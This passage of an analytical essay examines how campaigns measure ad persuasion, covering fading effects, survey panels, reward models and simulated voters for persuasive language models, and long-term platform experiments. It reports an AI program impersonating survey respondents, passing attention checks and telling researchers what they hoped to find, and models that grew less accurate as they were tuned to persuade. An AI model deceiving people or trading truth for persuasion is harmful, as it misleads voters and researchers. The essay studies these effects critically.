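The effects of ads also fade with time. In 2006 Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomize when its television ads started in each media market and how heavily they ran. They reported in 2011 that the heaviest advertising raised Perry's support by about 5 points in the week it aired, according to daily polls, but the effect had largely disappeared a week later. Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) studied the 2000 presidential race and several 2006 races, using natural variation in where ads ran rather than an experiment. They also found that most of the effect faded quickly, although some of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential race.

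The effects of conversations may last longer than those of ads. In a separate 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tested political conversations with GPT-4o and found that roughly 40% of the immediate effect remained after a month. But the conversations were about policy issues, and people paid to discuss an issue at length may remember it better than people who saw a 30-second ad. In Ohio, the early gains from canvassers' conversations had disappeared when Kalla and Broockman surveyed voters again near election day.

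A survey taken soon after people see the ads would rank them correctly if all effects faded at the same rate, but when the rates differ, it favors ads with brief effects. Suppose ad 5 has an immediate effect of 2 points that halves every 3 days, and ad 11 has an immediate effect of 1 point that halves every 30 days. The effect after t days is the starting effect multiplied by (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life in days.

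| Days after viewing | Ad 5 | Ad 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 21 | 0.02 | 0.62 |

A campaign that surveyed people on the same day or two days later would choose ad 5. If the ad runs three weeks before the election, ad 11 is about 40 times as effective as ad 5. The campaign could reinterview people after a week, but this costs more, and some of them won't take the second survey.

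Packer accepts that fading effects give campaigns a reason to advertise close to election day, but argues that they should also start early, because people repeat what has persuaded them and a story takes time to spread. Such spread is possible, and a test of isolated individuals would not detect it. But the post gives no measurements of this spread, and Swayable benefits when campaigns begin testing sooner.

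#### Who will actually vote

An ad can also win over people who then don't vote. Todd Rogers and Masa Aida (2014) compared what 29,403 people said in seven pre-election surveys with official records of who voted. Many people who said they would vote didn't, and many who said they wouldn't did. Past voting predicted turnout better than people's own predictions did.

Suppose one ad wins over 20 of every 1,000 people in a test, but half of them won't vote. Another wins over 14, of whom 90% will vote. The first ad gains 10 votes and the second nearly 13, so the campaign should run the second. If the company can match respondents to the voter file, it can give more weight to people who vote regularly. Many online panels don't collect the names and addresses needed for matching.

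The best evidence that survey tests rank messages correctly comes from outside elections. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. Variations that were more effective at changing attitudes or intentions were usually more effective at changing behavior too, and by similar amounts. This is a good reason to prefer a measured change in intention over a rating or a forecast. But the review compared broad types of message, while a campaign has to choose between particular ads whose effects may differ by half a point.

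#### Whether the panel resembles the electorate

People who take online surveys for money differ from voters in general, but this matters less for a message test than for a poll. A message test can still be accurate if the panel and the electorate hold different opinions, as long as ads change both groups' opinions by similar amounts.

Who takes the survey doesn't matter much if an ad works about equally well on everyone, and there is some evidence that ads do. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found similar effects among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and in battleground states and elsewhere. Hewitt and colleagues found similar effects among men and women, and somewhat larger ones among independents than among partisans.

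These comparisons only include people who finished a survey. In the 2016 experiments, 42% of those who started didn't finish. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of people who were likely to drop out, and found no sign that the ads had caused people to leave. But weighting corrects only for characteristics the survey measures. People who pay little attention to politics might respond differently to ads, and they are less likely to finish a survey about political ads.

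### Survey answers written by AI

A message test also depends on real people answering it. Online panels had trouble with this even before language models. In a 2022 test by the Pew Research Center, 12% of respondents under 30 in an online opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless respondents like these often fail simple attention checks, which companies use to remove them.

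In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that AI can get past those checks. He built a program that used a language model to answer surveys as a person of a given age, education and background. It kept track of its earlier answers and matched its writing to that person's education. It passed standard attention checks in 99.8% of 6,000 attempts. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a panel might pay $1.50, so anyone who can open many panel accounts has a financial incentive to do this.

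Westwood's demonstration doesn't show how many real survey answers come from such programs. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) surveyed people on the research platform Prolific, and about a third said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. This is a milder form of the problem, because these were real people who may still have given their own views on a 0–10 scale.

Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 false answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in close national polls from 2024. Randomization protects a message test from this attack. If some respondents are programs that always support the same candidate, chance spreads them evenly between the ad and placebo groups, and subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels their support. But programs that ignore the ad still dilute the measured effect. If they make up 20% of respondents,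 a true effect of 1.2 points will appear as 0.96, and the test will need about 56% more people to detect it.

Randomization can't remove the bias from programs whose answers depend on which ad they see. Westwood found that his program could guess what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that supported it. Suppose 5% of respondents are programs, and the true effect is 1.2 points for ad 2 and 0.8 for ad 14. Ad 14's purpose is obvious, so programs that see it raise their stated support by 10 points, while those that see ad 2 don't change their answers. The measured effect of ad 2 is 0.95 × 1.2, or 1.14 points. For ad 14 it is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.26 points, so the survey ranks the less effective ad higher.

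A larger sample wouldn't correct this. An optimizer that repeatedly used the panel's answers to revise its ads would make the ads' purpose more obvious, because that raises the score, even if voters found the new versions no more convincing.

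## Reward models and simulated voters

A survey can compare a few dozen finished ads, but a language model writes many thousands of drafts during training. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly small training run in which models wrote four answers to each of 64 prompts at each of 500 steps, or 128,000 answers in all.

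Suppose a campaign wanted people to score 128,000 drafts. If survey answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment, measuring the average answer for one draft with a standard error of 1 point takes 400 people. Scoring every draft this way would take 51 million interviews and cost about $77 million at $1.50 each. Training can average over noisy scores, so the campaign might show each draft to only one person. It would still need 128,000 interviews in 500 rounds, and each round would have to finish before the next could begin. If the drafts' true effects differed by only half a point, most of the differences in scores would be due to chance.

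Developers therefore use a second model in place of the audience. It can be a reward model, like the one Meta trained on clicks, or a simulated voter, which answers survey questions with and without the message so the operator can compare the answers.

A score from a reward model or simulated voters is a prediction of a proxy, and the prediction adds its own error. Suppose ads' effects in a survey correlate at 0.9 with their effects on votes, and a reward model's scores correlate at 0.4 with the survey effects. If the reward model's errors are unrelated to votes, its scores correlate at only 0.36 with the effects on votes.

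### A reward model trained on opinion change

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) provides the best evidence on reward models of persuasion. In three experiments, UK adults chatted with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. The experiments had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 when people who took part more than once are counted only once.

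Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured each model's effect by comparing the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They also randomly assigned the models one of eight prompts. Most prompts described a strategy, such as telling stories or presenting facts, but one only told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

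The researchers used 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to train a copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, which predicted at any point in a conversation how much the person's opinion would change. In the later experiments, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. With 12 candidates, an average conversation of seven turns needs 84 scores while the participant waits, and no survey could supply them in that time.

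A weakness of the training data is that one person's change of opinion isn't a treatment effect. Some people would have changed their answer anyway, and some are easier to persuade than others. A reward model can improve its predictions by identifying such people from what they type, but this doesn't help it choose a reply, because all 12 candidate replies are for the same person.

Even so, the method worked well for two open Llama models, which anyone can download and modify. Without the reward model, they moved opinion by 7.3 points on average, and the reward model added 2.3. It raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, according to a preprint of the study, which made that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. However, the reward model that chose the smaller Llama's replies was itself a version of GPT-4o.

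For commercial models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the reward model added only 0.6 points to an average effect of 9.8. It made no detectable difference to them in the second experiment and added 0.8 points in the third.

A simple formula helps explain the difference. If the candidates' true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with them, then choosing the top-scoring reply gains

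r × s × m

on average, where m is 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Raising the number of candidates from 12 to 20 therefore adds only 15% to the gain. The gain is also small when s is small, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write replies that are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that some of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade, so they contained no skill to copy. Giving models personal information about participants, such as their age and party, added 0.4 points.

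The follow-up to the first experiment found that roughly 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. No reward model chose replies in that experiment, so the follow-up can't show whether the effects of replies selected for their immediate impact last as long as those of other replies. The reward model learned only from ratings people gave right after the conversation, so, like a same-day survey of ads, it could favor messages whose effects fade quickly.

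### Why accuracy fell as persuasion rose

The researchers used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the models' messages. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. In a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives differences in percentage points.

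| Change | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to the Llama models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training the Llama models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling the larger Llama model to use made-up information instead of facts | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

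Models were most persuasive when prompted to present facts and evidence. They moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when prompted only to persuade. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for only 0.35 of the 2.3 points they gained. The rest must have come from something else, such as better-chosen claims.

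Making more claims doesn't by itself reduce the share that are accurate. If every claim were equally likely to be wrong, a conversation with 25 claims would contain more errors than one with 10, but in the same proportion. Either the additional claims must be less reliable, or the models must become less careful with all of them. *How do AI models persuade?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker material.

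The most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training fit this explanation. They moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. If the first 5.6 claims in the most persuasive conversations were as reliable as the average, about 35% of the other 17 were inaccurate.

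False claims might also persuade better than true ones, since a model can invent a statistic to fit its argument. The researchers tested this by telling the larger Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. The test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of about −1.7 to 0.3 points for the change in persuasion. This rules out a large benefit from that small increase in inaccurate claims, but lying could still help in general.

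Two other results suggest that inaccuracy is a byproduct. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training the Llama models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them detectably less persuasive. So an optimizer could probably avoid some false claims with little loss of persuasion, but a score based only on opinion change doesn't reward it for doing so.

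Participants rated the issue immediately after the conversation, with little chance to check what the model had told them. In a real campaign, opponents and journalists would check some of the claims. A false claim that the reward model had scored as a success could then lose votes for the candidate.

### How developers build simulated voters

A reward model like this one requires tens of thousands of conversations with real people, while a simulated voter can require none. The operator describes a person to a general-purpose language model, shows it a message and asks how that person would answer a survey question.

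The description used to simulate a person is called a persona. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) covers several kinds, including a full profile of a real person, a summary of that profile, demographic facts alone and an empty persona. A simulation of a particular real person is often called a digital twin.

Some personas are very detailed. Park and colleagues based theirs on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. According to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, the resulting agents reproduced those people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would match 68%.

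Other tests have been less encouraging. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes a study which found that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they copy. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compares three leading models with ten high-quality surveys of the US and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups, such as people with low incomes, were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group, so a campaign that relied on the models to learn how groups differ would have done better to assume no differences.

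The Pew Research Center also found that digital twins estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). Another chapter of Pew's report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. Ratto found that models exaggerate these differences on some topics and understate them on others, so a campaign can't fix the problem with a single correction.

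In 14 Senate races in the 2026 midterms, simulated survey data missed the actual vote margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and polling averages from the same day missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races are a small sample.

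### Predicting opinions and predicting effects

A simulated electorate that is 8 points too Republican could still rank ads correctly if the error were the same for every ad, as an unrepresentative survey panel can.

A model can also simulate realistic responses and still misestimate treatment effects, which is the objection raised in the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026). *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) tested models against field trials in rural Ghana and in Sweden that encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Models that had not learned from pilot data misestimated vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their estimates of the treatment effects varied erratically in sign and size.

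Models tuned on pilot data could predict individual decisions in Sweden, where the questionnaire asked about attitudes toward vaccination. The models made the experiment's estimates up to 15% more precise, but a standard statistical model using the same attitude questions did about as well. The paper concludes that models can reproduce the outcomes people report without learning how an intervention changes those outcomes.

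The strongest evidence for simulation comes from *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 70 US survey experiments with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in each condition, then predicted each effect by subtracting one condition's average answer from another's. In an earlier version of the paper, the predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85.

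GPT-4 can't simply have memorized the results, because the correlation was also high for studies that hadn't been published or posted before its training data ended. Its predicted effects were too large, but this wouldn't change a ranking of ads if every effect were inflated by the same proportion. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may predict better.

Predictions can correlate highly with results across many experiments and still be too inaccurate for a campaign to choose between two ads. Suppose the true effects in the archive have a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 then implies prediction errors of about 3.1 points, even after correcting for the inflated predictions. The true effects of ads for one candidate may have a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. With errors of the same size, the correlation among those ads would be about 0.16. It could be higher,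 since errors that affect all the ads equally would cancel, but the archive-wide correlation doesn't show that it is.

Megastudies, which test many treatments for the same problem at once, are closer to a campaign's choice among ads. In 15 of them, with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations than in the main archive, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Broockman and colleagues found that people who work in politics barely beat chance, but pooling removes much of the error in individual forecasts, so the comparison with pooled experts is more favorable than that finding suggests. This level of accuracy would make a simulated panel a useful, inexpensive aid in choosing which ads to test.

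Predicting which people will respond to a message is harder. In 2025, Cui, Li and Zhou used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. An optimizer that matches ads to audiences relies on interactions, such as an ad working better on young people than on retired people.

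*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) treats a simulated test as a surrogate for a test on people. This surrogate is unusual because a simulated answer is not a step between seeing an ad and voting and, unlike a click, doesn't come from somebody who might vote. The case for using it therefore rests entirely on evidence that its predicted effects match effects on people. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) finds simulated answers unreliable as a replacement for human data and studies ways to combine the two.

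### Simulating how people change their minds

A persona describes who a voter is but not how strongly the voter reacts to evidence. Cheng and colleagues tried to supply this missing part with cognitive models, which are equations that describe how people update their beliefs. One of these, named after the economist David Grether, can be written as

odds after = (odds before)^α × (strength of evidence)^β.

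The strength of evidence for a belief is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a candidate would keep the local hospital open. The voter then hears evidence with a strength of 4.

| Voter | α | β | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rules of probability | 1 | 1 | 50% |
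| Reacts too little to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Gives too much weight to prior beliefs | 2 | 1 | 20% |

The same message moves the first voter by 30 points and the third not at all. Training only against voters like the first would give an optimizer a misleading measure of how well evidence works.

The method was tested on trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. A language model played the court and decided whether to convict as the evidence came in. Large models could follow the equations when the prompt included them, but small models generally could not. Training reduced the small models' errors by 26.5% on average, even for values of α and β outside the range they had trained on.

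To compare equations with personas, the researchers estimated α and β from real verdicts in 446 sessions of an eighteenth-century court. With stronger models, prompts that included these values matched the verdicts more often than persona prompts did, by roughly 4.7% to 9.1%. The equations had an advantage because their parameters came from the court's own decisions. A campaign would need similar data on how voters react to evidence, and these court records are a poor source for that.

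The team then trained small models to persuade. Models trained on a mixture of simulated listeners changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on listeners that followed the rules of probability. The advantage held when the listener was GPT-5-mini. This is a reason to vary a simulated audience, but GPT-5-mini is also a language model, so the result doesn't show that training on a mixture would make models better at persuading people.

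### Whether gains transfer to other listeners

A model trained against one simulated listener might learn tricks that work only on that listener. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, examined this by training a small Llama model to persuade a larger Llama and then testing it on two models from other developers. The listeners rated their support for a claim from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The table shows how far they moved on average over three rounds of persuasion. The last column is for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that had no special training in persuasion.

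| Listener | Small model before training | Small model after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |

Training helped against all three listeners, and the persuaders ranked in the same order with each. A second training algorithm gave similar results. Cheng and You take this as evidence that the small model learned more than how to exploit the Llama listener. But the gain against Qwen was small, and the trained model did slightly worse than before on one of the four sets of topics.

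The size of the effect depended heavily on which model played the listener. Before training, the small model moved Mistral more than six times as far as it moved Llama. A campaign that used one of these models as its simulated voter could not tell which number, if any, was close to the effect on people.

Transfer between models is also weaker evidence than transfer to people. Language models go through similar training on similar text, so they may share mistakes about what convinces people. For example, if all three listener models gave too much weight to statistics, a persuader that learned to cite more of them would score higher with all three.

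Cheng and You asked 45 participants to read transcripts of 149 conversations and judge the listener's reactions. The participants generally found the listener's changes of opinion reasonable in direction and size. But a reader can find a reaction reasonable without reacting the same way, and the study didn't measure whether the messages changed the participants' own opinions. Cheng and You also cite earlier work by Durmus and colleagues, in which models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human judgments.

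### What would validate a simulated voter

Before using a simulated voter to train an optimizer, a campaign needs evidence that the simulator can predict differences in the effects of messages. The evidence should come from issues that were not in the simulator's training data, because campaigns often have to respond to new events. The predictions also have to remain accurate for messages that an optimizer finds by searching for high scores, because such a search tends to find the simulator's mistakes.

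A campaign could test all of this at once by writing 20 messages about issues that arose after the simulator's training data ended, having the optimizer revise them to raise their simulated scores, and randomly assigning people to read an original message, a revised one or none. If the simulator predicted that the revisions would add 3 points and they added only 0.5, most of the predicted improvement would not be real. With a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an average gain of 1 point takes about 6,300 people reading originals and 6,300 reading revisions, spread over all 20 messages.

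The reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues built comes closest to passing. They measured its gains in randomized experiments with people, after it had selected the messages. But the later experiments used essentially the same issues as its training data, so they don't show how well it would handle a new issue. Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies is also a much milder form of optimization than training a model for hundreds of steps to score higher on the reward model.

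The studies of simulated voters leave larger gaps. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared a language model's predictions with people's responses, including in studies that could not have been in its training data, but nobody had optimized those treatments against the model. Cheng and You optimized messages against a simulated listener, but they measured the gains only on other language models.

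## What long-running online experiments found

Large online platforms can check whether their proxies lead to good decisions because a few of their experiments run long enough to measure both early and late effects. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users each run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Most last two weeks or less, but the companies want to know how a change will affect their business over several months or longer. A campaign that tests an ad in September has the same problem, with far less data to study it.

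### How often early results mislead

The August 2026 paper by Sigerson and colleagues gives the broadest account of what platforms have learned. The experts at their workshop largely agreed that a change with a good effect in the first week or so usually still has a good effect months later. The size of the effect is much less stable than its direction. When Pinterest introduced badges, which alert users to something new, the number of daily users rose 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

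Other effects grow over time. On social media, a change to the ranking of posts can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, it reaches about 15% of that size after 7 days and 28% after 14. A one-week test might show the direction of the effect correctly but would greatly underestimate its final size.

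The experts also agreed that an autosurrogate, the short-term value of the same metric that matters in the long term, is often hard to beat. For example, to predict how often people will use an app over six months, a company can count how often they used it in the first week. A surrogate index is harder to explain and often does little better. However, the experts mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier standard than predicting the size of an effect.

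The best public data come from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 tests of the algorithms that personalize the service. The tests compared 1,098 altered versions with the existing one. For each version, the researchers used data from the first 14 days to predict its average effect over 63 days, then compared the prediction with the measured effect. They assumed that Netflix would launch a version if its effect was positive and statistically significant.

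The two-week and two-month decisions agreed about 95% of the time. Precision was 79%, which means that 79% of the versions that passed the two-week test also passed the two-month test. Recall was 65%, which means that the two-week test found 65% of the versions that passed at two months. Together, these percentages imply roughly the following counts:

| | Launch at two weeks | Don't launch at two weeks | Total |
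|---|---|---|---|
| Launch at two months | 68 | 37 | 105 |
| Don't launch at two months | 18 | 975 | 993 |
| Total | 86 | 1,012 | 1,098 |

Only about one version in ten passed the two-month test. A company that never launched anything would therefore make the "right" decision 90% of the time, without looking at any data. Most of the 95% agreement comes from the 975 versions that failed both tests. For a company looking for improvements, it matters more that the two-week test missed over a third of them. (The 95% must refer to launching or not launching. About 79% of the two-month results were not significant, compared with 86.5% of the two-week predictions, so the two can't have agreed on significance more than 92.5% of the time.)

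The errors were mostly harmless, since none of the versions that passed at two weeks had a significantly negative effect at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that speed makes up for the missed improvements. With 65% recall, Netflix would need about 53% more tests to find as many improvements, but it could run up to four times as many if each test lasted two weeks instead of two months.

But the Netflix study somewhat overstates how well early data predict later results. The 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so 22% of the period being predicted is already in the data used to predict it. Both results also come from the same people, so a chance difference between the groups can lead to the same wrong decision at 14 days and at 63.

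Effects at Microsoft also kept their sign. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction because users had adjusted to the change, and found none. They also warn that early trends are usually noise. In one example, a metric climbed steadily for four days and seemed about to turn positive, even though both groups were seeing the same thing. An optimizer that reallocates money every day would respond to many such trends.

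Companies may see few reversals partly because they stop the tests that would reveal them. Kohavi and colleagues advise against extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. This saves time, but if a change hurts at first and would have helped later, the company will cancel it and never record the reversal. But the workshop participants think the published literature overstates reversals, because reversals make more interesting stories. Systematic evidence is scarce, so the claim that reversals are rare rests on the informed judgment of people who have seen many private results. That judgment is least reliable for changes that start badly.

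### Where the sign did reverse

According to Sigerson and colleagues, reversals are more common with changes to content quality or relevance, in games that push players hard to spend money, and in some price tests. Content quality has the most published cases.

Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer rules about quality. The most important rules removed were those against clickbait and "ad farms", low-quality pages that exist to show ads. After one month, this group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active, as Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The early result comes from an internal document and the later one from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Neither the size of the later decline nor its margin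 of error is given, so the case is good evidence of a reversal but not of its size.

YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5%. By three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group whose recommendations YouTube had left unchanged. A rule of stopping tests that look bad after a couple of weeks could have led YouTube to abandon the change just before watch time began to recover.

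Facebook saw the same pattern when it began sending only the notifications it considered relevant. People at first spent less time on the app, but after a year they were spending more time on it than the control group, according to Sigerson and colleagues. Notifications show how a proxy can reward too much contact, because each one can bring a person back today while making the next one easier to ignore.

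Instagram reduced its notifications in another way, by replacing a model that selected notifications people were likely to click with one that estimated how much difference each notification would make. Meta (2022) reported that Instagram then sent far fewer notifications with no decline in engagement. So a sender can reduce contact without an early loss of engagement if it removes the messages that weren't having an effect.

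#### Worse search results that looked like success

A bug in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, shows most clearly how a reversal happens. The bug gave some users very poor results, but the number of different searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads had become more useful relative to the search results. Bing's executives were then judging its progress by its share of all searches and by revenue, so the bug counted as a large improvement by those measures.

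Microsoft also made search results worse on purpose. *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013) describes a 47-day experiment with 2.2 million users in early 2011. A random half got results from an older, inferior ranking algorithm. These users made about 2% more searches per session on the first day. Their number of sessions per user, a measure of how often people come back, also rose for three days, then began to fall. The drop became statistically significant after almost two weeks.

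Many users noticed nothing, because the first few results were often unchanged. Song and colleagues therefore looked at about 5,000 people whose first badly affected search came after the third week, and compared them with similar people in the control group. For six or seven days, these users searched more, trying to get a good answer. But they had 5% fewer sessions in the first few days and as much as 20% fewer later. They also began to use the search engine for easier tasks, such as finding the website of a company they could already name.

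The choice of metric mattered as much as the length of the test. An optimizer that counted searches would have selected the worse algorithm for weeks. One that counted sessions would have selected it for three days, and clear evidence against it would then have taken almost two weeks to appear. But the share of searches that ended with a person clicking a result and staying there for more than 30 seconds dropped immediately, so a company that tracked this measure could have seen the harm on the first day.

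The damage can also continue after the test ends. After a different bug gave some Bing users a very bad experience, their behavior had not fully returned to normal three months later. The results of a new experiment on the same users during that time would have included the effects of the old one.

### How people learn to ignore ads

Showing more ads usually brings in more clicks at first. But if the ads are poor, people learn to ignore them, and if the ads are good, people become more willing to click. Google's researchers call these effects ads blindness and ads sightedness.

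Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search engine shows more ads and clicks immediately rise by 20%, but users gradually become 25% less willing to click on any ad. Clicks eventually settle at 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90 of their old level, a loss of 10%. If half of the drop in willingness takes 30 days, a test would still show a gain of about 12% on day 14, and clicks wouldn't fall below their old level until about day 48.

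This learning is hard to measure while the test is running because the two groups are seeing different ads. A change in the season or the ad system can alter the immediate effect of those ads by more than the size of the learned effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two ways around this problem in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*.

One way to measure how ads change users' later clicking is to show both groups the same ads for a period after the test ends. Any remaining difference in how readily they click must come from what they experienced during the test. The method is simple and reliable, but the company has to wait until the test is over, which typically takes about three months.

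The other method gives results during the test. Each day, Google picks a fresh random set of users who usually see the old ads and shows them the new ads for that day only. It compares them with users who have seen the new ads all along. Both groups see the same ads that day, so a difference in clicks shows what the long-term group has learned so far.

Google used this method on ten changes to the number and ranking of its ads. In each case, users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially, and that level depended largely on the quality of the ads. Hohnhold and colleagues built models that could predict the level for new changes of the same kind, although the effects of changes to the visual design were much harder to predict. Partly because of these studies, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and it reports that both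 users and the business benefited.

Even Google had little data for these models, because each data point was an experiment that took months. With so few data points, a model with many variables can fit past results closely and still predict the effect of the next change poorly. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore preferred simple models that people could understand. A campaign that wanted to learn how its messages wear out would have far fewer experiments to learn from.

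### Pandora's 21 months of ads

The music service Pandora ran one of the longest published tests of how many ads people will tolerate. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned listeners to hear three, four or six ad breaks per hour. Each break had one ad, two ads, or a number that alternated between one and two. Goli, Huang and colleagues analyzed the results for almost 35 million listeners in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (2024). The group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest.

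More ads led people to listen less, but the full effect took 12 to 15 months to appear. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% in the first months and 0.07% at the end. A test that lasted only a month or two could therefore have underestimated the final effect by a factor of three.

Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or quitting Pandora. About 18% came from shorter listening on the days they used it. A company that measured only listening time on the days people used the service would have missed most of the decline.

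The right length for a test also depends on which outcome is being measured. More ads led some people to buy an ad-free subscription. In a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year to settle, according to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*.

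Goli and colleagues then asked whether Pandora could have learned the same things without an experiment. They applied several standard statistical methods to the control group, in which some listeners happened to hear more ads than others. The table gives the estimated change in total listening for each additional ad per hour.

| Method | Change in listening |
|---|---|
| Randomized experiment | −2.1% |
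| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% |
| The same comparison, adjusted for age, zip code and past listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand between cities and age groups | −11.5% |

Every method without randomization exaggerated the effect, and the more sophisticated ones were further off. One likely reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour, which makes ads look more harmful than they are.

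In the Pandora experiment, each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points. Observational methods wrongly suggested that more ads would lead to fewer subscriptions, which would have seemed plausible because annoyed listeners might lose interest in Pandora.

A campaign would have a similar problem if it compared voters who saw many of its ads with voters who saw few, because platforms choose who sees them. Judging by Pandora's results, adding more information about each voter may not fix this and may make it worse.

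### Why elections are harder

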